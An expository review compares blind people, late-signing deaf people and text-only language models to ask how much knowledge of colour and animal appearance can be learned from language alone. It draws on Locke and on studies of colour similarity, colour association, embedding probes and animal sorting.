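# What people born blind or deaf show about the knowledge of text-only language models

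## The question, the people and the models

People who are blind from birth learn about colour, light and the look of distant things largely from what other people say. A text-only language model is a program that learns only from written text, without images, sound or bodily action. Researchers compare the two to study how much of what people know about the world language can supply by itself. Deaf people who first encountered a full language years after birth provide a contrasting case, because they could see and touch things throughout childhood but had little or no language.

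The question is much older than the experiments. In a statement published by the National Eye Institute (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny traces to the philosopher John Locke the intuition that a blind person could learn, as an arbitrary fact, that marigolds are yellow and still not understand yellow. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) also attributes to Locke the idea that the blind person might call marigolds "yellow" and think the word describes their texture.

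The marigold in Locke's own text belongs to a different argument. Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, imagines two sighted men, one of whom gets from a violet the sensation that the other gets from a marigold. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, both would sort flowers the same way, and nobody could ever find out. (That is worth remembering whenever an experiment compares how people name and sort colours. On Locke's view, agreement in naming and sorting leaves the sensation itself untested.)

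Later in the book, Locke describes a blind man who has studied colour through books and friends, and who boasts that he now understands scarlet. He says it is "like the sound of a trumpet." Locke thinks the man could not have given a better answer. A definition explains one word by several others that stand for different ideas. Scarlet is a simple idea with no parts, so no combination of other ideas can produce it, and it can enter the mind only through the eyes. Words can explain a complex idea such as a statue to a blind man, because he already knows shape by touch, but they cannot explain a picture or a rainbow to him. Locke's claim is therefore narrower than its reputation, since he accepts that language can build new ideas from simple ones the senses have supplied.

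The trumpet answer was also less foolish than Locke made it sound, because the blind man had picked up something true about how sighted people talk. *Aligning sensations*, a recent paper on the same passage, points out that people do describe red as "loud" or "blaring".

### The charge of verbalism

In the twentieth century the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth raised a similar worry about blind people. He held that they use visual words with no sensory basis, a habit he called verbalism, and that it seriously harms their thinking. Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues (2012) review the idea's later history in *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects*. Cutsforth had read words aloud to blind children and asked them to list each object's attributes. Children blind from birth gave visual attributes in 48% of their answers, and children who had lost their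 sight later did so in 65%.

Later research undermined the diagnosis. Nolan compared blind and sighted children on word association and found no difference. Harley found high scores for a broader kind of verbalism, in which a child defines a word but fails to identify the object by touch. But many of his objects were miniatures, and a child who can't recognise a toy cow by hand may still know real cows well. Rosel and colleagues asked blind and sighted children aged 6 to 14 to make up stories and again found no difference. Verbalisms became more common with age in both groups, as one would expect if children were simply learning to talk like adults.

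The psychologist Susanna Millar came closest to testing knowledge. She read out pairs such as "ball, round" and "snow, black" and asked children whether the two words fitted. Sighted children made errors on 2% of pairs and children blind from birth on 4%. The blind group's errors came from its youngest members. Millar also pointed out that sighted people know a great deal they have never perceived. For example, they understand the word "dragon" without having seen one.

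Chauvey and colleagues then ran their own comparison of ten French adults blind from birth and ten who were sighted but blindfolded. The two groups made about the same number of visual references when they described their parents, but the blind adults referred to sound more often. The groups did not differ when they described a toothbrush or a set of keys in their hands, and both referred to touch most often.

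These studies refute the claim that blind people's visual talk is a symptom of anything, but not Locke's view, because a child could pass Millar's test just by remembering the phrase "white as snow".

### Perceiving, being told and working it out

A person can learn that an elephant is grey by seeing one or by being told. A person who has never seen a robin or heard anyone mention its feathers can still infer that it has them, because robins are birds and birds have feathers. Inference is easy to overlook. Locke's blind man tries to learn from explanations, and the debate over verbalism was mostly about whether words that blind people had heard meant anything to them.

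Kim and colleagues worked out what to expect if blind people learn how things look by being told, and what to expect if they infer it. If they learn mainly by remembering descriptions, they should disagree with sighted people most about whatever is hard to put into words. If they mainly infer, they should agree with sighted people most about features that follow from the kind of thing an object is, even when those features are hard to describe. Both routes depend on language, but in the second, people use what they hear as premises and draw the conclusions themselves. The same question applies to a language model. A model might produce "grey" after "elephant" because the two words often appear together in its training text, or because it encodes something more general from which the answer follows.

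### What each comparison can test

If adults who have never seen but have ordinary language know something, sight is not necessary for knowing it. If they don't know it, sight may still be unnecessary, since they may lack the fact only because nobody mentioned it. The description "ordinary language" is less accurate for early childhood. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) found that the vocabulary of 40 blind children was on average about half a year behind that of sighted children.

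Blind people's success with visual words is also limited as evidence, because they may understand many of these words through their other senses, as Ostarek and Bottini (2021) observe in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. Staring, for example, goes with muscular effort and fixed attention, which a blind person can feel. A blind person who understands "stare" therefore shows that understanding the word doesn't require sight, but perhaps not that it requires no sensory experience at all. Colour is a stricter test, because no other sense gives access to it. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023) write in *Consensus Paper* that a person blind from birth can learn about colour only through communication.

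If a model trained only on text encodes a fact, then text was sufficient for learning it. Success by blind people can't establish this, because they also learn by touching, hearing, moving around and talking with people who respond. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a model that learns from text to a person born blind who learns from language how animals look. The comparison holds for colour but is much weaker for shape, which blind people can feel and the model can't.

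The amounts of language differ as well. By age 20, according to figures that Xie and Alanwar cite, a person has taken in somewhere between 30 million and 400 million words, a thousand to a hundred thousand times less than a large language model's training text. A model's success shows that the information was in that text, and leaves open whether a human lifetime of listening would be enough to extract it. (Whether a system with nothing but words can mean anything by them is a separate dispute, about grounding, which a later section takes up.)

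### Deaf children and the timing of language

Researchers can test whether early language is necessary by studying deaf people who learned their first language late. Most deaf children have hearing parents who know no sign language. Children usually get hearing aids or cochlear implants months after birth, and these restore hearing only partly. Parents who decide to sign have to learn as they go. A deaf child may therefore have no fully accessible language, signed or spoken, until months or years after birth, which is called late language exposure.

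In extreme cases the wait for a first language lasts into adolescence or adulthood. *Argument ordering in simple sentences is affected by age of first language* describes eleven deaf adults whose immersion in American Sign Language (ASL) began between the ages of 9 and 21. Before that, nine of them had communicated with their families by gesture. A gesture system that a deaf person invents with family is called homesign, and some deaf adults who never join a signing community rely on one all their lives. Homesigners come closest to perceiving the world without a conventional language, although they do communicate.

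If late-exposed deaf children do worse than hearing children on a task, the cause could be the delay in exposure to language, deafness itself or something about signing. Deaf children who sign from birth, usually because a parent is deaf, make it possible to separate these explanations because they were exposed to language on time. If they match hearing children while late-exposed children fall behind, neither deafness nor signing can be the reason. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (Quam, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that children who sign from birth reach language milestones on the usual schedule and perform like hearing children on several tests of thinking.

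Their own study crosses the two factors. It has 57 hearing children who learned English from birth, 27 deaf children who learned ASL from birth, 41 deaf children who learned spoken English later through hearing devices, and 28 who learned ASL later. The late groups also separate a child's age from the child's experience of language. These normally increase together, so a hearing five-year-old has had five years of language.

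The control is good but not perfect. In *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the late signers learned from hearing parents who were not fluent, so their exposure to sign language was more limited as well as later. In the study by Quam and colleagues, the late signers' families scored lower on education and occupation than the early signers' (37 against 49 on a scale that runs to 66), so the analysis has to adjust for that difference. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* reviews a study in which deaf children of hearing parents had vocabularies on a par with the control group's when the children were exposed to ASL by six months. This is some evidence that timing matters more than having deaf parents.

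### Who takes part

People born blind are rare, and studies of them are small. Kim and colleagues tested 20 blind adults, 16 of them women, at one convention of the National Federation of the Blind in Orlando. The group averaged more than 15 years of education. People who travel to such a convention and volunteer for an experiment are probably better connected, and perhaps better informed about the sighted world, than blind people in general. Their results are therefore better evidence of what is possible without sight than of what is typical among blind people.

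Small samples also make "no difference" a weak finding. With 20 people in each of two groups, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, which is a big gap for psychology. Averages can hide individual differences, too. Banks and colleagues mention a study of 12 people blind from birth whose colour judgments resembled sighted people's overall but varied widely from person to person.

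Blindness also varies in its cause, its severity and the age at which it begins. Among the ten adults blind from birth in the study by Chauvey and colleagues, the causes included a tumour of the retina, inherited retinal diseases and a detached retina, and were unspecified for four people. "Congenitally blind" here means blind from birth with at most faint perception of light. Studies of the "early blind" also include people who lost their sight in their first years, and someone who could see for two years has seen colours such as yellow.

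When deaf adults who were exposed to language late do badly on a test, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a lack of language or a lack of schooling. Nine of the eleven ASL learners were born outside the United States and had received little or no special schooling before they immigrated.

### How a language model learns

A language model learns by predicting words. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model a stretch of them. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty:

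penalty = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and moves on to more text. The procedure doesn't refer to bananas or colour, but a model that gives "yellow" a higher probability than "purple" after "the banana was ripe and" gets smaller penalties, so training adjusts the parameters to capture whatever regularities in the text make that prediction possible.

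This training produces word embeddings, lists of numbers (typically hundreds or thousands) that each stand for a word. Older programs such as word2vec, from 2013, learn one fixed list per word from the words that occur around it. In newer models the list changes with the sentence, so "orange" the fruit and "orange" the colour get different lists. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two embeddings, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

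Two words can have similar embeddings for two reasons. They may often appear together, as "banana" and "yellow" do, which is called first-order co-occurrence. They may also appear near the same other words, which is called second-order co-occurrence. "Scarlet" and "crimson" may seldom share a sentence, but their embeddings are similar because both appear near "robe" and "blush". A model can therefore encode a similarity that no sentence in its training text states.

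### Two ways of probing

Probing means testing what a model encodes, and the simpler method is to ask it questions. A researcher can have a model rate how alike red and orange are, do the same for every other pair in a set of colours, and compare the pattern of ratings with the pattern people give. The pattern of which items are close and which are far apart is called the set's similarity structure. Researchers can question a model much as they would question a person in an experiment, which makes the two easy to compare. But the answers can change with the wording of the question, and the model may repeat something from its training text, possibly including published results of the same experiment.

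The other method examines the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. To find out whether a model encodes the size of animals, a researcher could take the embeddings of 100 animal names, fit a simple formula that predicts size from the embeddings of 80, and check its predictions on the remaining 20. This check is essential because, with thousands of numbers per word and only 80 animals, a formula can fit almost any set of sizes by chance. Good predictions on the remaining 20 show that the embeddings contain information about size, but the model may or may not use that information when it produces text.

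### Which models count as text-only

Most leading models of 2026 also train on images, and many on sound, so they can't show what a model can learn from text alone. Studies instead use word embeddings, older models such as GPT-3, and text-only models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. A closed model that accepts only text from its users may still have trained on images, so calling it text-only is sometimes a guess. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported exam scores for versions with and without vision, but it did not disclose how it had built the training data.

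"Text" also includes more than conversation. Web pages contain picture captions and numerical colour codes, which specify a shade by its amounts of red, green and blue. A model trained on these pages is still text-only, but its training data includes something close to a table of colour measurements, which few blind people ever study.

The reliance on older models affects how to interpret the results. If an old, small text-only model encodes some fact about the visible world, that fact was recoverable from text, regardless of how later models perform. A failure is ambiguous, because the text may have lacked the information or the model may have been too weak to extract it.

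## Which colours are alike and what they suggest

People know at least two kinds of thing about colours in general. Colour similarity is about how the colours are arranged: red is nearer to orange than to green. Colour association is about what colours suggest: red is hot and blue is cold. A person could have one without the other, for instance by memorising that anger is red and envy is green with no idea which colours lie between them. (The colours of particular things, such as bananas, come later.)

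### The colour wheel without sight

In the 1970s the psychologists Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper gave people nine colour names and asked how alike the colours were in each of the 36 possible pairs. They then used multidimensional scaling to draw a map of the colours, in which distances match the judged similarities as closely as possible. For 14 sighted adults, the colours formed a circle in the order of the spectrum, from red through orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue and purple to violet, which sits next to red. For six adults blind from birth, the colours formed only two clumps, one warm and one cool, and the answers varied a lot from person to person.

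Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, describes those early results and reports a similar test with more people. She tested 48 college students around New York: 16 who were totally blind by six months of age, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15, and 16 who were sighted. Each student received 36 cards, each naming a pair of colours in type or Braille, and ordered them from the most similar pair to the least. Marmor told them to count two colours as similar if they blended into each other. This time the answers of all three groups produced the colour wheel. The students blind from birth differed only in reversing two pairs of neighbours, gold and yellow, and purple and violet.

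The students blind from birth differed widely from one another, which the group result doesn't show. A two-dimensional map accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' answers, but only 44% in the blind students' answers. For individual blind students, the figure ranged from 8% to 83%. It was above 50% for seven of the 16, and for every sighted student. So some blind students had an excellent grasp of the wheel and others had almost none. Those with higher verbal IQ did better, but the link was at least as strong in the sighted group, so it may have more to do with the sorting task than with blindness.

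The students blind from birth made colour wheels of about the same quality whether or not they said they had used the spectrum or something like it as a guide. Five said they had, and ten said they hadn't. This suggests that the successful students hadn't just memorised the order of colours in the rainbow. When Marmor asked how they had learned about colours, they mostly mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted people. A few remembered the spectrum from science classes.

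Shepard and Cooper (1992) reported less encouraging results in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*. All their totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with colour-blind people.

The colour-blind participants may be the more informative group. Their map collapsed along the red-green dimension when they judged the colours themselves, but formed the normal circle when they judged only the names. They had therefore learned relations among colours that they can't see. One of them, a rod monochromat, sees light and dark but no hue, and this person's judgments of the names were also roughly normal. This is only one case, but it suggests that the blind participants' difficulty didn't come simply from never having experienced colour.

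Marmor thought that age and sample size might explain why her results differed from the early ones. Her students were also a select group, with an average verbal IQ of 114. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) cites a 2018 study by Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis that also collected similarity judgments for pairs of colours. Again, some people blind from birth gave answers that formed something like the colour wheel. This shows that people can learn the arrangement without sight. It is still unclear why many blind people don't learn it.

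### The same arrangement in text

To test a model, researchers need a map of colours to compare it with. They usually use CIELAB, a coordinate system that gives each colour three numbers: its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB roughly match how different two colours look to people with normal vision.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this map with three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They located each of 18 common English colour words in CIELAB by averaging the colour samples that people had given that name. They then extracted the models' embeddings of the same words and compared the similarities between colours in CIELAB with the similarities between the embeddings.

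A small example with invented numbers shows how such a comparison works. Four colours make six pairs:

| Pair | Similarity judged by people (1 to 9) | Cosine of the model's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 8 | 0.70 |
| green, blue | 6 | 0.75 |
| orange, green | 4 | 0.50 |
| red, blue | 3 | 0.65 |
| red, green | 2 | 0.60 |
| orange, blue | 1 | 0.45 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the order matters. Take any two rows and ask whether the two columns agree about which pair of colours is more alike. Six rows allow 15 such comparisons. Here the columns agree on 12 and disagree on three. (People put red–orange above green–blue, for example, and the model's numbers reverse them.) A statistic called Kendall's tau subtracts the disagreements from the agreements and divides by the total:

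tau = (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6

A tau of 1 means complete agreement about the order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the exact reverse.

In Abdou and colleagues' study, the best scores for BERT and ELECTRA were about 0.25 when the colour words appeared in sentences. At that score, a model matches CIELAB on about five of every eight comparisons, where chance would give four. The match was loose, though it was statistically reliable and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

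Fitting a formula to predict a colour's CIELAB coordinates from the embeddings of the words people use for it gave a stronger result. With BERT's embeddings, the formula explained about 75 percentage points more of the variation in the coordinates than it did when the colours were shuffled. But counts of the words that occur within one to three places of each colour word scored 70 to 72 on the same measure. Most of the information the formula used was therefore available from these counts.

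The models' arrangement of colours matched CIELAB less well for words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better for words that modify a wide variety of nouns. How often a word appeared in sentences like "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference, so the models don't seem to have learned the arrangement mainly from sentences that say what colour something is.

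*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers have since reported related findings for other language models. However, the match depends heavily on the kind of colour description. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) used nearly a million descriptions from a website where anyone can name a colour. The match was low overall and fell further as the descriptions became more subjective. Yet the same models did well at filling in the missing word in comparisons, such as "darker" in "rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper". They could relate two descriptions even when the researchers couldn't place the descriptions accurately on the colour map.

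*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) repeated the comparison on five newer text-only models, including versions of Llama and Gemma. A language model revises its numbers for each word in a series of steps, called layers, before it predicts the next word. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the models' scores peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, usually in the first few layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last. Scores for descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while those for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal", reached only 0.07 to 0.10.

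A simple predictor could still use one of these models to tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. A sharp division between warm and cool, with an imprecise arrangement within each group, resembles what Shepard and Cooper first found in their six blind adults. The resemblance may be partly superficial, because a predictor can classify "dark green" correctly just by learning to associate the word "green" with cool colours.

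### What a matching arrangement leaves open

Even if a model arranged colour words exactly as people do, that wouldn't settle which colour each word names. If an evenly spaced colour wheel is turned by a third, "red" lands on green, "green" on blue and "blue" on red, but every distance between words stays the same, and so does tau. The measure that Loyola and colleagues used in 2026 ignores rotation by design. Locke's example of the violet and the marigold is similar, but it swaps two colours instead of turning the whole wheel.

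Real colour space is lopsided, which weakens the example. The most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues, so a turned wheel wouldn't fit exactly. Someone who had both the arrangement of the words and a full set of colour experiences might therefore match the words to the experiences by looking for the best fit. But a person blind from birth has only the words, and so does a text-only model. When researchers fit a formula from embeddings to CIELAB, they supply the colours and specify which word goes with each.

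Marmor made the same distinction in her own results. Her students had learned how colour words relate to one another, and she saw no reason to think they used the words any less well in sentences. But she expected them to lack the link from the words to the colours, so that a student who had got the colour wheel right would still be unable to point to something red if they gained sight.

### Hot red and cold blue

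Colours' associations seem easier to learn from talk, since people say things like "red hot". In a 2021 study, Saysani, Corballis and Corballis asked 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, all speakers of New Zealand English, to rate nine colours on 17 scales. Each scale had seven points between two opposites, such as cold and hot, unripe and ripe, or selfless and jealous. The two groups' average ratings were very similar, but the blind participants agreed less with one another. On a measure where 1 means identical ratings, agreement was 0.35 among the blind participants and 0.49 among the sighted.

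Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, tested whether these ratings could be predicted from text. They trained word embeddings on a large collection of American fiction and added ratings from 130 sighted American students. To place a colour on a scale, they used a method called semantic projection, which draws a line from one end of the scale to the other and measures how far the colour word points along it:

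projection of blue on cold–hot = cos(hot − cold, blue)

Suppose that each embedding has three numbers, which record how strongly a word tends to appear near "fire", "ice" and "day". (In real embeddings, individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.) Let hot be (3, 1, 4) and cold be (1, 3, 4). Subtracting cold from hot gives (2, −2, 0). Both words have the same number for "day", so it cancels, leaving only the differences between them.

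Let blue be (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives 2 − 4 + 0 = −2. The lengths of the lists are about 2.83 and 3, so the projection is −2 / (2.83 × 3), or about −0.24. The projection is negative, so blue lies towards the cold end. If red is (2, 1, 2), the same calculation gives about +0.24, towards the hot end.

The projections predicted both groups' ratings. When a colour's projection was one standard deviation higher, sighted people's ratings were 0.40 standard deviations higher and blind people's were 0.33 higher. The figure for blind people is uncertain because there were only 12 blind participants. Its plausible range is 0.24 to 0.41, which overlaps the range for sighted people.

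The exact figures also depend on the analysis. Van Paridon and colleagues had earlier reported 0.68 for sighted people and 0.46 for blind people, using only the New Zealand ratings. The sighted figure could have fallen because the later analysis added different people. The blind participants' ratings were the same in both analyses, so their figure must have fallen because the statistical method changed. In both analyses, ordinary text predicts blind people's colour associations fairly well.

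A few very obvious pairs, such as green and unripe, seem to explain only a small part of the effect among blind participants. Van Paridon and colleagues adjusted for such pairs using a database of word associations, in which 18% of people's responses to "unripe" were "green". The adjustment reduced the effect from 0.46 to 0.37.

### Where in the text the associations come from

To find the sentences responsible, Van Paridon and Lupyan then deleted particular kinds of sentence from the fiction, trained new embeddings on the rest and checked how well the new projections predicted people's ratings.

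The researchers first deleted every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives, such as "his lips were blue with cold". This removed 1% of the text and made no measurable difference to the predictions. They then deleted sentences containing words whose embeddings were closest to those of the colours and adjectives, such as "snow" for "cold". This removed 80% of the text and weakened the predictions.

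For a third deletion, they asked 100 students to name something that fitted both a colour and an adjective. A typical answer is "ice" for blue and cold, or "banana" for yellow and ripe. At least two students agreed on each of 242 such words. Deleting the sentences that contained these words removed 31% of the text and did the most damage.

Embeddings get worse with less text, whichever sentences are removed, so comparing the 1% deletion directly with the 31% deletion would be unfair. But the 31% deletion did more harm than the 80% deletion, which the amount of text can't explain. The likely explanation is second-order co-occurrence, in which words such as "ice" link "blue" to "cold". Deleting a random 31% of sentences would provide a cleaner comparison.

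Another experiment supports this explanation more directly. The researchers modified the training program to record how far each sentence moved "blue" along the line between hot and cold. They then examined the 1,000 sentences that contributed most to the word's final position. "Cold" occurred 447 times in them, "hot" 326 times and "blue" 303 times, but only a few sentences contained more than one of these words. One highly informative sentence described cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine, without mentioning blue.

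These results concern one kind of program, which compares words by the contexts they appear in. As van Paridon and colleagues point out, a direct pairing of two words therefore contributes little to the similarity of their embeddings. A child who hears that someone's lips were blue with cold, however, may simply remember it. The deletions show that the indirect route is sufficient for an embedding and make it plausible that blind people use it too, but blind people may also learn a good deal from direct statements.

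The choice of text also mattered. Fiction gave better predictions than transcripts of speech, film subtitles or a collection of web pages about ten times its size. Van Paridon and colleagues suspect that this is because novels contain many idioms such as "green with jealousy" and "red with anger". Transcribed speech gave the worst predictions, which counts against the idea that blind people learn these associations mainly from conversation. But the transcripts were largely of news programmes and talk radio, which may not resemble talk at home. Among 100 sighted students, the researchers found that those who read more fiction didn't give ratings any closer to the ones predicted from fiction.

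### Larger models and finer shades

Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found that embeddings trained on fiction even predicted people's colour associations better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 trained on far more text, so in this case the kind of text mattered more than the amount. This is not very surprising, because a general-purpose model also learns from technical manuals and web pages, where "blue" may be the colour of a link or a cable.

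In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) used 71 precise shades instead of nine colour words, and 70 concepts that ranged from "carrot" and "lion" to "justice" and "beside". Hundreds of American students had rated how strongly they associated each concept with each shade. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the same ratings and identified each shade by its numerical colour code (#FFFFFF for white).

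GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.70 to 0.73 on average, depending on how the researchers phrased the request. The average rose to 0.80 when they supplied an image of the shade with its code. They estimated that the average ratings of one group of people would correlate with those of another at 0.93, and used this as a ceiling. GPT-4 did best on concepts with a few strongly associated colours. Once the researchers accounted for this, it made no difference whether a concept was concrete or abstract.

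These results are impressive, but the colour codes make them a poor parallel to blindness. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the codes as a textual counterpart of vision. GPT-4 also may not have been a text-only model.

The same study includes a cleaner test, which compares two small open-weight models of the same size. Qwen-3, which takes only text, reached an average correlation of 0.39 with people's ratings, and its counterpart that also takes images reached 0.50. Text alone gave Qwen-3 a moderate grasp of what fine shades suggest, and images improved it. It is unknown how much of the 0.39 came from ordinary language and how much from colour codes.

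### Is red heavier than yellow?

Some associations are harder to trace to any object. For example, most sighted people say that red is heavier than yellow. This may be because sight and touch share some low-level coding, or because people learn the link from how words are used.

Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, asked 46 early-blind and 46 sighted people in Italy and Belgium which of the two colours is heavier. All the blind participants had lost their sight before the age of three and reported no memory of colour. The published statistics imply that 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind participants chose red. Both results are above chance, and the difference between the groups is also statistically reliable.

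When asked whether a boulder is sour or sweet, 38 of the blind participants and 32 of the sighted ones said sour, so the gap on the colour question is unlikely to mean that blind participants were less willing to go along with odd questions. The gap appeared only for colour, as we would expect if seeing colours strengthens an association that language can also teach. But this is one question about one pair of colours, and the blind participants may also have come across fewer sentences that convey the association.

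Results for other senses and for emotions fit the same pattern. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match musical tones to named colours. People blind from birth chose much the same tones as sighted people, except that they didn't distinguish red from green. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, compared 64 colour-blind men with 66 others. The two groups linked colours to emotions in very similar ways, with a correlation of 0.82 when the men read colour words and 0.80 when they looked at patches of colour.

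### Colour metaphors

If colour associations come from the statistics of language, a text-only model should handle colour metaphors well. *Statistical or Embodied?* (Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2025) tested this with colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults, painters and the language model GPT-3.5. According to Savchuk's account of the study, *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (2025), more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men picked the best and worst match for various words from a list of a dozen colours. The words included academic subjects, numbers and invented words such as "gricker", and few had a standard colour.

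Between 20% and 40% of the men chose the same colour for a given word, compared with about 8% expected by chance. For example, they most often chose blue for "math" and grey for "gricker". GPT-3.5 chose blue for "math" even more consistently than people did, but it chose green for "gricker". Grey and green both begin with the same two letters as the invented word, so spelling or sound may have played some part. Overall, the colour-blind men agreed more with the other men than either group did with the model.

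The model did worse when the task required it to use its associations. Asked for the opposite of the colour of "math", people most often said pink and GPT-3.5 purple. The model also had trouble with new metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy" (an example from USC Chan, the University of Southern California division where one of the researchers works). Painters were the group most likely to explain such phrases by drawing on experience of colour.

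Nadler and colleagues conclude that bodily experience may play an important part in reasoning about colour. They may be right, but their comparison can't isolate colour vision as the cause. Colour-blind men still see some colours, and GPT-3.5 lacks much else that they share with other men. The model is also several generations old, so its failures may have come more from weak reasoning than from missing experience. People blind from birth would be a much better comparison, because they have never seen a colour but can reason about metaphors.

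*The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* comes closer to that test. Its first experiment found no difference between blind and sighted people in how well they understood familiar visual metaphors. But familiar metaphors are an easy case, because a common phrase can acquire a second meaning that a blind person can learn like any other word, without thinking about its connection to sight.

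## What animals and everyday things look like

Knowing what a kind of thing looks like means knowing its shape, texture, size and colour. A person can know how colours relate to one another, or what they suggest, without knowing what colour a hippo is. Blind people can in principle learn shape, texture and size by touch, but few ever touch a hippo. Animals are therefore a good test of how much people can learn about appearance from language.

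### Sorting animals without sight

In their 2019 study, Kim and colleagues gave 20 blind adults cards with animals' names in Braille. The participants ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture and then by colour, making as many piles as they liked. Twenty sighted adults of similar age and education did the same with printed cards.

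For each of the 435 possible pairs of the 30 animals, the researchers calculated what share of blind participants and what share of sighted participants had put both animals in the same pile, then correlated the two sets of shares. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants consistently made colour piles such as white animals (polar bear, sheep and swan) and pink ones (pig and flamingo). The blind participants' colour piles showed no such groups.

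These figures compare group averages, which agree better than individuals do because personal quirks cancel out. When the researchers compared each person's shape piles with those of the sighted group, sighted participants scored 0.60 on average and blind participants 0.46, a gap small enough to be chance. For colour the scores were 0.53 and 0.12, and no blind participant's sorting could have been mistaken for a sighted person's. When the same people sorted the animals by habitat, the two groups' results correlated at 0.83, so neither the sorting task nor ignorance of the animals explains the blind participants' low colour scores.

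Both groups also knew the rough order of size. They agreed that elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants systematically judged bears to be bigger than cows, or giraffes to be taller than elephants. On average, sighted participants gave 81% of the animals exactly the same place in the size order as a separate sighted group had, and blind participants 50%. (This is a harsh measure, since one misplaced animal also shifts its neighbours.)

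### The puzzle of colour

If blind people learned how animals look mainly by remembering descriptions, colour should have been easy. Kim and colleagues asked the sighted participants to describe their piles and measured how far they agreed on the words. They used Simpson's diversity index, which is the chance that two descriptions picked at random are the same:

D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the total number of words people used for an animal, and n is the number of times they used each word. If six people call an animal "grey" and four call it "silver", D is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 0.47, which is also the average score for colour. Texture scored 0.17 and shape 0.11, because people's descriptions of shape were long and varied. Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape, which was the hardest feature to describe, and least about colour, which was the easiest.

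Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from other things they know about it, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. An animal's kind is a much better guide to its shape and texture than to its colour. For example, polar bears, sheep and swans are all white but otherwise have little in common.

The blind participants' mistakes are the best evidence that they inferred what animals look like. Half said that hippos have fur and 30% said that elephants do, which is a sensible guess about a mammal. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes gave the better answer. Most blind participants said that sharks have scales, while 75% of sighted participants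 said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

Even when sorting animals by colour, the blind participants grouped related animals together to some extent. Their piles correlated at 0.21 with the animals' evolutionary relatedness, compared with 0.03 for the sighted participants' piles.

The study did not rule out other explanations. One is Locke's point that blind people know shape by touch but have no experience of colour. Another is that sighted people seldom mention animals' colours, even though they can easily describe them when asked. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this second explanation at the time.

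### Four letters

In September and October 2019, the journal that had published the study printed two critical letters, each with a reply.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that the study had been too quick to reject language as an important source of such knowledge. They took word embeddings learned from ordinary text and measured, for example, whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The program that produced the embeddings had no mechanism for explicit reasoning, yet the similarities between animals' embeddings correlated with people's judgments of shape, texture and colour, though the embeddings captured much less about colour than about shape. Verbs of light such as "twinkle" gave similar results. The embeddings also recovered part of the animals' taxonomy, which matters because blind people need some source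 for facts such as that ostriches are birds.

Text therefore contains information about how animals look and which ones belong together, but blind people may not extract it in the same way.

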